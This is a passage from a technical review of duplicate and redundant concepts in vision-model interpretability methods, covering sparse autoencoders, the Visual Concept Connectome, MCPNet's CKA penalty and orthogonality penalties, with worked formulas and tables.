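The first score can miss a feature that the network has rotated into another direction, and the second fails if either autoencoder did not learn the feature. Järve and colleagues keep the higher of the two scores. A high score doesn't prove that two features are the same, for the same reason that a high correlation doesn't.

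Some features stayed near one layer, while others spread across several. Extracting concepts from each layer separately would find the spread-out features more than once. The layer in which a feature was easiest to detect could also shift during training. These shifts happened mostly early in training and were more often towards earlier layers.

Other concepts are new to the later layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three ViTs, with about 6,600 hand-labelled features. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the later ones. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only those that fitted inside a single patch. A feature several layers later responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

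The researchers also tested whether earlier features cause later ones. They selected the features most important to a class score, removed those in one layer and measured how much the selected features in later layers weakened. The reduction was about 54% on a score averaged over different numbers of features, compared with 31 to 36% for randomly chosen features. This link could mean that the later feature combines several earlier ones, or that it is the same feature passed on through a skip connection.

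*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a clearer case of new concepts. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. Most features in layer 24 responded either to a single ImageNet class or to many unrelated classes. By layer 36, 90 features each responded to every class in a larger group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The class token contained little information in the early layers, so the study cannot show whether the patch tokens already represented some of these groups.

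### The Visual Concept Connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extracts concepts from several layers of a trained network and estimates how strongly each one contributes to concepts in later layers. The method uses 50 images of one class and has three steps.

The method first divides each image into a few segments by clustering the activation vectors of the last chosen layer. It then enlarges each segment to the resolution of the preceding layer and clusters that layer's activations only inside the segment. It repeats this down to the first chosen layer, so every segment lies inside a segment of the layer above.

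The table compares the average size of these segments in ResNet50 with that of ACE's, as a percentage of the image.

| Layer | VCC | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 47.9% | 2.1% |

Kowal and colleagues point out that their segments grow with the receptive field, while ACE's do not, because ACE divides the image by colour, regardless of layer. The growth comes partly from the cutting rule. A segment can never be larger than the one that contains it, so the average segment size cannot fall with depth in any network. But how fast the segments grow depends on the activations. In a ViT, for example, the average sizes were 10.0, 24.4, 35.8 and 54.1%.

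The cutting rule also guarantees overlap between layers. If a segment of average size in layer 3 lies inside one of average size in layer 4, their containment is 1 and their IoU is 23.9/47.9, or 0.50. For layers 1 and 4, containment is still 1 and the IoU is 0.09. These values would be the same even if the two layers represented entirely different properties, so they are not evidence that the network repeats a concept.

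The second step finds the concepts. The method blanks out everything around each segment, enlarges the segment to the network's input size and passes it through the network up to the layer it came from. It then clusters the activations of all segments from that layer and discards small clusters. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) objects that masked segments probably differ too much from the images the network was trained on, which could distort the activations at every depth.

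Because the method clusters each layer separately, it can find a persistent concept in every layer. The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* gives an example from a ResNet18 trained to recognise bird species. For the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the method found the colour blue in the first two stages and branches in the first three.

Boubekki and colleagues avoid these separate entries by joining the activations of several layers at each position before clustering. In a test on 200 bird species, they trained a classifier on the share of each image that each cluster covered. Its accuracy was 61.6% with clusters from the last stage of a ResNet50 and 66.0% with clusters from the last two stages combined, so the earlier stage added useful information. Adding a third stage lowered the accuracy to 54.6%.

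The third step of the Visual Concept Connectome links the concepts using a version of TCAV that replaces the class score with the distance to a later concept's centre. A link's strength is the share of the later concept's segments whose activation moves closer to that centre after a nudge towards the earlier concept.

These links suggest how a network composes its concepts. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, a middle-layer concept for "wheel on the road" drew on separate concepts for wheels and asphalt in the previous layer. The three concepts share pixels and appear in the same photographs, so they could look redundant when measured by IoU and correlation. A penalty that separated them would disturb a combination the network may need.

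Repeats across layers can also help locate an error. When a ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues followed the image segments through the layers. The tricycle's folding hood already resembled a rickshaw concept in layer 2, and still did in layers 3 and 4. A list with only one entry for the hood would not have shown where the mistake began.

The number of concepts falls in the later layers. In ResNet50, the method kept an average of 10.4, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 concepts in the four layers. When Kowal and colleagues included every layer of three other networks, the number peaked at about 20 when 30 to 40% of the way through the network and ended at about two, typically the object and its background.

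Part of this decline may come from the method. The average segment sizes imply about 24 segments per photograph in layer 1 of ResNet50 and two in layer 4. Fifty photographs therefore provide roughly 1,200 segments for clustering in layer 1 and 100 in layer 4, so fewer clusters in layer 4 are large enough to keep. Kowal and colleagues adjust the minimum cluster size for each layer, but this may not remove the effect completely.

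To test whether the concepts matter to the network, they chose one at random in each of four layers and suppressed it while the network classified images from 50 ImageNet classes. They subtracted the concept's direction from the activations $z$ with increasing strength $\epsilon$:

$$z' = z - \epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

Subtracting a concept's direction $q$, the centre of its cluster, reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions. In MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, accuracy averaged over all subtraction strengths was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions. This supports the claim that the concepts affect the output, but it does not show that they are distinct, because two copies of one concept would both pass the test.

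### A class loss that does not discourage repeats

Repetition within one layer has other causes, and one of them is the training objective. A classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the probability of the correct class rises. For two classes whose scores differ by $s$ in favour of the correct one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-s}\right)$$

Suppose a channel segment for white heads contributes 2 to the score difference, so the loss is 0.127. If a second segment detects the same white head and contributes another 2, the loss falls to 0.018, although the network has no new information about the bird. Doubling the weight of the first segment would reduce the loss by the same amount, so cross-entropy alone does not favour either solution.

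Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours duplicating a concept because splitting a weight between two copies lowers the penalty. A single weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while two weights of 2 add 8 in total. Training also pushes a confident classifier less strongly to learn a different concept, such as yellow feet, because the gradient for all concepts shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

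The evidence that duplicates arise this way is indirect, because none of the studies cited here isolates the class loss as the cause. MCPNet learned two prototypes for white heads when trained without its similarity penalty, which fits the explanation. Boubekki and colleagues summarize Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec as concluding that different neurons share the same information, which fits too. Nguyen and colleagues found a dominant principal component in oversized networks, and this could also make many channels rise and fall together.

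Comparing networks trained with and without labels would be more informative. Kowal and colleagues did this for ResNet50 and VGG16. They did not count duplicate concepts, but they found fewer low-level concepts in the versions trained without labels. They attribute this to the random colour changes used in that training, which make colour a less reliable cue.

### More clusters than concepts

ACE and the Visual Concept Connectome both divide a layer's segments into 25 clusters, deliberately more than the expected number of concepts. Kowal and colleagues explain that this reduces the risk of missing a concept. Both methods then discard clusters with too few images, but two large clusters can both remain even if their centres nearly coincide.

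The clustering algorithm, k-means, can split a group even when there is no gap in the data, because it minimises the squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two clusters instead of one cuts the average squared distance by a factor of four, from 1/12 to 1/48. A gradual change from pale to dark blue sky could therefore become two sky concepts.

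Kowal and colleagues show a possible example from GoogLeNet, another older convolutional network. The last layer had four concepts for the class "jay". One contained blue jays, one contained other jays, and two contained background. They conclude that the network separates the subspecies. That may be true, but k-means could also have split a continuous range of birds into two clusters. The same uncertainty applies to the three ocean surfaces that ACE found. One could test either case by repeating the clustering with fewer clusters and with new photographs, and checking whether the same boundary appears again.

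Using fewer clusters can also mix unrelated properties in a single entry. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, looked for concepts along the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. One direction that mattered for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. Clustering the images along this direction separated it into two concepts, one for the graphics of the police logo and one for dog fur.

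### Properties that occur together

Properties that often appear together in photographs can produce similar concept vectors, even when the network represents them separately. Suppose white heads add a vector $h$ to the activations, and yellow beaks add a vector $k$ of the same length at a right angle to $h$. A simple concept vector is the average activation of images with the property minus the average activation of images without it.

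Let each property occur in half of the images, and let $g$ be the gap between how often beaks are yellow on birds with white heads and on other birds. The two concept vectors and their cosine are then

$$c = h + g\,k, \qquad d = k + g\,h, \qquad \cos(c,d) = \frac{2g}{1+g^2}$$

If 90% of white-headed birds have yellow beaks, compared with 10% of other birds, $g$ is 0.8 and the cosine between the concept vectors is 0.98, so they are almost identical even though $h$ and $k$ are at right angles. If the properties were not associated, the cosine would be 0. The linear classifier used in TCAV can separate the two concepts better than a difference of averages can, but only if its examples include enough white-headed birds without yellow beaks.

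Fong and Vedaldi's results for AlexNet fit this account. When they learned vectors without locating the concept, the vectors closest to "dog" were those for "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same images as dogs. Graziani and colleagues also state that the vectors of unrelated concepts may be closely aligned, but they do not measure how often this happens.

Co-occurrence can also lead a network to repeat concepts. If two properties always appear together in the training images, the network can classify those images without distinguishing them. The Visual Concept Connectome of VGG16 for churches included a concept for "church roof with sky in the background", composed of separate concepts for roofs and sky. The network seems to have kept both and added a concept that combines them.

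Testing the network on images in which the properties occur separately can help identify the cause. If the activations for a white head and a yellow beak differ on these images, the network distinguishes the properties and the original examples were too uniform. If the activations are still the same, the network has merged the properties, and extracting concepts from that layer again cannot separate them.

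### Oversized dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder with more dictionary entries may split a broad concept into narrower ones, so that "bird head" becomes "white head", "red head" and "dark head". Researchers call this feature splitting. The narrower entries may be useful distinctions, or they may divide the data more finely than the network does.

A related effect is feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general one. Suppose the vectors for "bird" and "white head" have length 1 and are at right angles, and a photograph contains one unit of each. Two separate entries would represent the photograph with activations that add up to 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them would need an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), which reduces the sparsity penalty. The "bird" entry then stays inactive for white-headed birds. Its cosine with the combined entry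 is 0.71, but the two are rarely active together, so correlation would not reveal their overlap.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines when an autoencoder uses many dictionary entries for one feature. It begins with features that are either present or absent. In this model, one entry reconstructs a feature perfectly and a second brings no benefit, so the extra entries in a larger dictionary go to new features instead of duplicating existing ones.

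Features that vary continuously are different, because each entry can cover a different part of the range. Researchers trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which could represent the angle of a curve. With 4, 8 or 24 entries, each entry covered its own arc, and smaller arcs reduced the loss slightly. The circle could take up dozens of entries before the loss stopped falling. If 24 entries are evenly spaced, neighbouring vectors are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a similar pattern in the second layer of a ViT, where each curve detector responded to a specific angle and together they covered all angles. Merging these detectors would remove information about the angle, even though they are similar.

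The danger is that common continuous features leave too few entries for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature with $n$ entries is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features $D$ that a dictionary with $N$ entries discovers grows as

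$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. Every point on the circle is the same distance from the centre, so the feature always has the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders needed only about two entries per dimension, and additional entries hardly reduced the loss. They regard this result as probably the best argument that continuous features do not cause the problem in practice.

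They also looked for nearly parallel vectors in trained autoencoders and found relatively few in Gemma 2, a language model. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 entries whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97. In the one they examined more closely, each of these neighbours had stopped activating, so the pairs were left over from training and did not divide a continuous feature.

In Inception-v1, a convolutional image classifier, nearly parallel vectors were more common. In an autoencoder with 7,680 entries, 16 for each channel of the layer, a substantial share of the entries had a very similar neighbour. These similar entries could be parts of a continuous feature, or they could be duplicates, which the autoencoder's sparsity penalty does little to prevent. The penalty adds up the activation values, so it is the same for one entry with a value of 6 as for two copies with a value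 of 3 each. A penalty on the number of active entries would be twice as large for the two copies.

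## A similarity penalty between channel segments of one layer

MCPNet, the classifier that learned two prototypes for white heads, normally trains with a penalty meant to prevent such pairs. The penalty grows when two channel segments of one layer have a high CKA, meaning they arrange the same images in a similar way. Because the penalty acts during training, it changes the network as well as the explanation.

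Wang and colleagues start with a network trained on ImageNet and remove its last layer, which computes the class scores. They add no trainable weights. MCPNet consists of the remaining network, a way of dividing its feature maps, two loss terms and a rule for comparing images with classes.

### Dividing ResNet50 into 120 segments

With blocks of 32 channels, ResNet50's four layers have 8, 16, 32 and 64 segments, or 120 in total, as Wang and colleagues specify in their training command.

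The order of the channels in an ordinary ResNet50 is arbitrary, so channels 97 to 128 of layer 3 are not specially related before MCPNet's training starts. Training has to make each block represent a concept. Wang and colleagues chose blocks because earlier methods let every concept use all the channels of a layer and often had difficulty keeping similar concepts at right angles. Separate blocks can still represent the same concept, so MCPNet also needs a penalty on similarity between blocks.

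### The loss and the pairs it covers

For every batch of training images, MCPNet computes the debiased CKA between the segments of each layer. If layer $l$ has $M_l$ segments $S_{l,1}, \dots, S_{l,M_l}$, the loss for that layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i \le j} \mathrm{CKA}(S_{l,i}, S_{l,j}), \qquad N_l = \frac{M_l(M_l-1)}{2}$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of different pairs, but the sum also contains the terms with $i=j$, which are each segment's similarity with itself. That similarity is always 1. These terms add a constant $2/(M_l-1)$ to the loss, which has no gradient and does not affect training. (The conference version prints the same segment twice inside CKA. This must be a misprint, because the whole loss would then be constant.)

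| Layer | Segments | Pairs within the layer | Constant in the loss | Increase in the loss from one exact duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 0.286 | 0.0357 |
| 2 | 16 | 120 | 0.133 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 32 | 496 | 0.065 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,016 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |

The last column follows from the averaging. The layer averages have equal weight in the total loss, so a duplicate in layer 1 adds 72 times as much to the loss as one in layer 4. Within a layer, lowering one pair's CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the loss as much as lowering another's from 0.2 to 0.1, although only the first pair looks like a duplicate. A penalty on the squared CKA would put more weight on separating the most similar pairs.

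The 120 segments in the four layers can form 7,140 pairs. The loss covers the 2,660 pairs within a layer and ignores the 4,480 pairs across layers. CKA could compare the cross-layer pairs too, but MCPNet does not penalize a white-head concept that appears in both layer 3 and layer 4. A later variant, *MCPNet-CLL*, adds a loss that links concepts across layers.

The debiased form of CKA matters here because MCPNet trains on batches of only 64 images. With the biased form, the penalty would depend largely on batch size.

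### How positions enter the comparison

The formula uses the batch size as the number of samples, so each image, not each of the 196 positions in layer 3, counts as one sample. Wang and colleagues do not specify how they turn the 32 channels at those positions into a single description of the image.

One common solution is to join the activations from all positions into a long vector, as the greatx library does in its CKA code. For a segment in layer 3, this vector has 6,272 entries. The alternative is to average each channel over the positions, which leaves 32 numbers.

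The choice affects which images count as similar. Suppose two photographs each contain one white head, which gives a channel the value 6 at a single position. If the heads are in different places, the dot product of the long vectors is 0, so the photographs look unrelated. After averaging, they have identical descriptions.

The choice between long vectors and averages also affects what the penalty separates. With long vectors, segments for white colouring and feathered texture may have a high CKA because both vary with the position of the head. With averages, position no longer matters, but segments for white heads and yellow feet still have a high CKA if the same species have both. In either case, the penalty can push apart different properties that occur together, as well as copies of the same property.

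### One prototype for each segment

A channel segment produces many activation vectors, and MCPNet summarises them in one concept prototype. In the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, the 5,994 training images provide about 1.17 million vectors for each segment of layer 3, one per position and each with 32 numbers. MCPNet looks for the direction in which these vectors vary most, using a weighted form of principal component analysis (PCA). It weights each vector $v_n$ by its length $w_n = \lVert v_n\rVert$, so that strong activations count more:

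$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_n w_n v_n}{\sum_n w_n}, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_n w_n (v_n-\bar v)(v_n-\bar v)^{\mathsf T}}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The prototype $p$ is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the implementer also has to choose between $p$ and $-p$.

To measure how strongly an image shows the concept, MCPNet calculates the cosine between $p$ and the segment's activation vector $v_h$ at each position $h$. It keeps the highest value and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

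$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_h \cos(p, v_h)\right)$$

A photograph with three white heads can therefore produce the same response as a photograph with one. The response also doesn't depend on the strength of an activation, so vectors of length 6 and 0.06 receive the same value if they point in the same direction.

The penalty uses CKA, which depends mainly on strong activations across the whole segment, but the explanation uses prototypes, whose responses depend only on direction. Two segments can therefore have a low CKA even though their prototypes respond to many of the same images. Each prototype also covers just one of the segment's 32 dimensions. The loss does not penalize a segment for holding two concepts, such as white heads and red beaks, if no other segment holds them.

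### Classifying by the distribution of responses

Each image now has 120 responses, which Wang and colleagues call its multi-level concept prototype distribution. MCPNet averages these distributions over the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closest.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $D$ and $E$ with midpoint $Q = (D+E)/2$, it is

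$$\mathbb{J}(D,E) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k D_k \log\frac{D_k}{Q_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k E_k \log\frac{E_k}{Q_k}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions. A second loss term, the class-aware concept distribution loss, trains the network to make this rule work. For an image $x$ of class $y$ with distribution $D_x$ and class averages $D^c$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{CCD}}(x) = \mathbb{J}(D_x, D^{y}) + \sum_{c \ne y} \max\left(m - \mathbb{J}(D_x, D^{c}),\, 0\right)$$

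The first part pulls the image towards its own class. The second pushes it away from any other class closer than the margin $m$, which is 0.01 for ResNet50. The training objective is the sum of the four CKA losses plus 100 times the class loss. The factor is large because the divergences are small. Updating the prototypes and class averages takes a pass over the whole training set, so Wang and colleagues do it only once per epoch.

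Using all four layers can help when the later ones are ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, the high-level concepts' strong responses to an image fit both a grizzly bear and a buffalo, and the low-level concepts distinguish the two.

The class loss alone does not penalize duplicate prototypes. Suppose a network has ten prototypes that all respond with 0.5 to birds of class B. Birds of class A produce the same responses, except that the prototype for white heads responds with 0.9. After dividing each list by its sum, the divergence between the classes is 0.0049, which is below the margin. If a second prototype becomes a copy of the first and also responds with 0.9 to class A, the divergence rises to 0.0081. A prototype for a new property, such as yellow feet, would raise the divergence by the same amount, but may be harder to learn than the copy.

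### What happened to similarity and accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured the average CKA between the segments of each layer in ResNet50, using AWA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals. The last column below, calculated from these averages, gives the number of exact duplicates that would produce the average with the penalty if every other pair had a CKA of 0.

| Layer | Average CKA, baseline | Average CKA, with penalty | Exact duplicates consistent with that average |
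|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.070 | 2 of 28 pairs |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.084 | 10 of 120 pairs |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.016 | 8 of 496 pairs |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.014 | 28 of 2,016 pairs |

The decrease is large in every layer, but training minimised this same quantity, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. An average near zero also does not rule out a few duplicates, particularly in layer 4. If "baseline" means an ordinary classifier, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the two networks differ in their class loss as well as in the penalty.

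An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, separates the two losses. Wang and colleagues ran it on ResNet50 with Caltech101, a collection of 9,146 images in 101 categories:

| CKA loss | Class loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 44.85% |
| No | Yes | 94.21% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.88% |

Adding the penalty to the class loss lowered accuracy by 0.33 percentage points. The test set contains a quarter of the images, so the difference amounts to seven or eight images. Chance alone could explain this difference in a test set of this size, and the paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

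The CKA loss alone does poorly because it doesn't use the class labels. Its 44.85% accuracy is still far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, presumably because the network started with features learned from ImageNet. Testing those features with the same classification rule before training with either loss would have shown whether the CKA loss alone improved or damaged them.

Wang and colleagues compared the complete method, MCPNet, with ordinary classifiers on three networks and three datasets. MCPNet was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The exception was ResNet50 on CUB-200-2011, where MCPNet reached 80.15% and the ordinary classifier reached 77.94%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty because MCPNet also replaces the classifier.

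Wang and colleagues also tested MCPNet on unfamiliar animals. They trained it on some AWA2 classes, then gave it five photographs from each of the other classes to calculate the new class averages. It classified the remaining photographs from those classes with 73.79% accuracy, compared with 60.55% for an ordinarily trained network using the same classification rule. The concepts evidently carried over to new classes, but this experiment also did not include a version without the CKA loss.

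### Duplicates and prototypes without a clear meaning

The evidence that the penalty removes duplicates is mainly sample images. For each prototype, Wang and colleagues display the five images with the highest responses and use the map of cosines to show the relevant regions. Without the CKA loss, they saw more prototypes that seemed to repeat one another, such as the pair for white heads. The images and the lower CKA support their conclusion, but they did not count the duplicates with or without the loss, or ask independent viewers to identify them.

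MCPNet with the penalty also learned some prototypes whose images had no recognisable property in common, which Wang and colleagues call null prototypes. On AWA2, they point to one in layer 3 and four in layer 4. They attribute these to the network needing fewer concepts than it had segments. In support, they report fewer null prototypes on Caltech101 and CUB-200-2011, which they consider more complex.

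The penalty could also contribute to null prototypes. A segment that would otherwise copy "white head" can reduce its CKA by learning a new concept or by responding to an arbitrary mixture of images. Wang and colleagues do not say whether null prototypes also occur without the penalty, so their experiments cannot show whether it contributes to them.

If spare segments are the cause, smaller segments should produce more null prototypes, because each feature map then contains more segments. The researchers tried segments of 32, 16 and 8 channels but reported only accuracy. On CUB-200-2011, accuracy rose from 80.15% to 80.19% and then 81.22% as the segments shrank, which they attribute to finer distinctions between birds. On the other two datasets, the smallest segments were slightly less accurate than the largest. With 8 channels per segment instead of 32, ResNet50 has 480 segments and the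 number of penalised pairs grows from 2,660 to 43,280, so a single duplicate affects the average even less.

### A tenth of ImageNet

The three datasets have at most 200 classes each, so Wang and colleagues also tested MCPNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000. They trained it without pretrained weights on a random tenth of the training images and evaluated it on the full validation set. All the methods in the comparison used ResNet50 and learned prototypes.

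| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MCPNet | 61.73% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 58.15% |
| ProtoTree | 9.07% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 1.48% |
| PIP-Net | 0.10% |

Random guessing would score 0.10%, so PIP-Net learned nothing useful in this setting. The low scores suggest that some competing methods needed different training conditions, and only the comparison with ST-ProtoPNet is informative. Wang and colleagues argue that many earlier methods force the prototypes of different classes to be orthogonal, which becomes harder as the number of classes grows. They did not test this explanation separately.

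The sample images from this experiment show colours such as white and green in the lower layers, and animals such as goats and Shetland sheepdogs in the higher ones. This suggests that MCPNet still learns recognisable concepts with 1,000 classes. The paper doesn't report an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the same subset or the similarity between segments, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowers accuracy or makes the segments less similar at this scale.

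### What accuracy cannot show

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful. In the Caltech101 ablation, the versions with and without the penalty had almost the same accuracy, but one had more duplicate prototypes, so the two would give a reader different explanations.

MCPNet uses a high response to prototype 4 in its decision, but not the label "white head". People infer that label from five images, which may also share a blue sky or a particular pose. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) shows how much a prototype's appearance can differ from its function. The study trained a different kind of prototype network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The network's predictions were accurate and its displayed prototypes matched the digit 0, but the internal mechanism behind them corresponded more closely to the digit 1. MCPNet may not have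 the same fault, because it displays real photographs instead of generating pictures of its prototypes, but accurate predictions would not rule it out.

For a single image, Wang and colleagues infer the importance of an MCPNet prototype from the strength of its response. A prototype that responds with 0.9 to every class would rank near the top, although it hardly helps to tell the classes apart. Their measure for whole classes avoids this problem by calculating how much the average response varies between classes. To test a prototype's effect on a single decision, one could replace its response with its average over all classes and check whether the predicted class changes. For a suspected duplicate pair, one would replace both responses together, since either copy could otherwise compensate for the other.

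### MCPNet++

In 2026, Wang and colleagues published MCPNet++, which extends the method to transformers and keeps both the concept prototypes from several layers and the CKA loss between segments of the same layer. They describe the loss as a constraint that discourages redundancy but does not directly control what each segment learns.

A contrastive class-wise concept loss now makes the responses of images from the same class more similar and separates those of different classes. It has the same purpose as MCPNet's class loss and the same weakness, which is that two prototypes for white heads can both help to separate the classes. Training therefore still requires the CKA loss to discourage such duplicates.

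MCPNet++ also adds layer-wise dropout, which randomly removes the responses of one layer at a time during training, so the classifier cannot rely on a single layer. Wang and colleagues intend this to balance the use of low-, middle- and high-level concepts.

Layer-wise dropout may also encourage repetition across layers. Suppose two species differ mainly in whether they have white heads, and only layer 3 has a prototype for that property. Whenever training removes layer 3, the classifier loses the main evidence for telling the species apart. A second white-head prototype in layer 4 would preserve that evidence, because training never removes both layers at once. The CKA loss would not penalise this copy. Comparing the CKA between layers in models trained with and without dropout would show whether this happens.

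Such copies are also more likely in transformers. The published command for training a vision transformer, in Wang and colleagues' software repository, divides each of four layers into 24 segments of 32 channels. This gives 1,104 pairs of segments within layers and 3,456 between layers. The loss compares only segments within a layer, so it ignores 76% of all pairs, compared with 63% in ResNet50. Skip connections also allow a concept in channels 97 to 128 to reappear in the corresponding segment of a later layer.

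Wang and colleagues report that MCPNet++ achieves competitive accuracy with ResNet50 and with DeiT-B-16, a vision transformer, while explaining decisions at several levels. The project page does not compare versions with and without the CKA loss, so these results do not show what the loss contributes in a transformer.

MCPNet++ also uses a language model to generate several possible captions for each concept prototype from the images and patches with the highest responses. Similar captions could help identify possible duplicates, but they would not prove that two prototypes have the same function. The captions are based on the same kind of sample images that people used to label the original MCPNet's prototypes.

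An edited photograph provides more direct evidence about a decision. MCPNet++ mistook a wolf for a fox, but predicted a wolf after an edit turned the animal's fur grey. Wang and colleagues compared the concept responses before and after the edit. The example shows that fur colour affected this prediction, but not which of the changed responses was responsible, since one edit can change the responses to several prototypes in several layers.

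## Penalties that push concept vectors towards right angles

MCPNet's penalty compares how two channel segments respond to a batch of images. An orthogonality penalty compares the concept vectors themselves, so it needs no images. Researchers have used it in classifiers with built-in explanations, where it changes the network, and in sparse autoencoders, where it changes only the explanation.

### The sum of squared cosines

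Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be concept vectors of length 1, and let $C$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The product $G = C^{\mathsf T}C$ contains the cosine of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. The basic penalty adds up the squares of all the other entries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} = \sum_{i \ne j} G_{ij}^2 = \lVert C^{\mathsf T}C - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The penalty is zero only if all the vectors are at right angles to one another.

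Take two vectors with a cosine of 0.8, such as $c = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. The value 0.8 appears twice in $G$, so the penalty is $2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$. With $s$ for the cosine and the length of $c$ held fixed, the gradient with respect to $c$ is

$$\nabla_c \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} = 4s\,(d - s\,c) = (0,\ 1.92)$$

Training moves $c$ away from $d$ and $d$ away from $c$ by the same amount. After one step of size 0.1, with both vectors rescaled to length 1, each has turned by about 11 degrees and the cosine between them has fallen from 0.80 to 0.52.

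The length of this gradient is $4s\sqrt{1-s^2}$, which is greatest at an angle of 45 degrees. It is only 0.56 at a cosine of 0.99 and zero at a cosine of 1, so the penalty cannot separate exact copies, even though it is highest for them. Something else, such as the randomness of the training batches, has to separate them slightly first.

Squaring the cosines puts more weight on the most similar pairs. Lowering a cosine from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the penalty by 0.34, while lowering one from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it by 0.06. MCPNet's average CKA gives equal weight to both changes. But squaring also penalises a cosine of −0.8 as much as one of 0.8, although opposite vectors, perhaps for "lighter" and "darker", are not copies of each other. And if a method penalises plain dot products without fixing the vectors' lengths, training can lower the penalty by shortening the vectors without turning them.

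### More vectors than dimensions

Vectors at right angles to each other are linearly independent. If $a_1c_1 + \dots + a_mc_m = 0$, the dot product of both sides with any $c_j$ gives $a_j = 0$. A space with $p$ dimensions can contain at most $p$ linearly independent vectors, so the penalty cannot reach zero when $m$ is larger than $p$.

The lowest possible value follows from the eigenvalues of $G$. They add up to $m$, because the diagonal consists of $m$ ones, and at most $p$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $p$ are equal, which gives $m^2/p$. This is also the sum of all the squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the diagonal leaves

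$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} \ge \frac{m(m-p)}{p}$$

Dividing by the $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives a lower limit for the average squared cosine. The largest squared cosine cannot be below the average, so

$$\max_{i \ne j} |G_{ij}| \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-p}{p(m-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* has 8,192 vectors in 768 dimensions, so the bound is

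$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}424}{768 \times 8{,}191}} \approx 0.034$$

At least one pair of concept vectors must have a cosine of 0.034 or more in absolute value, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The vectors in a dictionary of this size can still, in principle, be very close to right angles to each other.

In a large dictionary, a low value of the basic penalty hardly shows whether duplicates remain, because most of the penalty comes from millions of harmless small cosines. For the aircraft dictionary, the bound gives a lowest possible total of about 79,200. Random vectors have an average squared cosine of $1/p$, so a random dictionary of the same size would score about 87,400. One pair of exact copies adds only 2 to this total.

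### Prototype classifiers

Early uses of the penalty compared only vectors of the same class, which kept the number of vectors being compared small. TesNet (2021) gives each class its own set of basis concepts and penalises departures from right angles within the set. Deformable ProtoPNet (2022) builds each prototype from several parts that can shift to follow an animal's pose, and applies the same kind of penalty to the parts belonging to one class. Two classes can still share a concept, which is useful when, for example, two species both have white heads.

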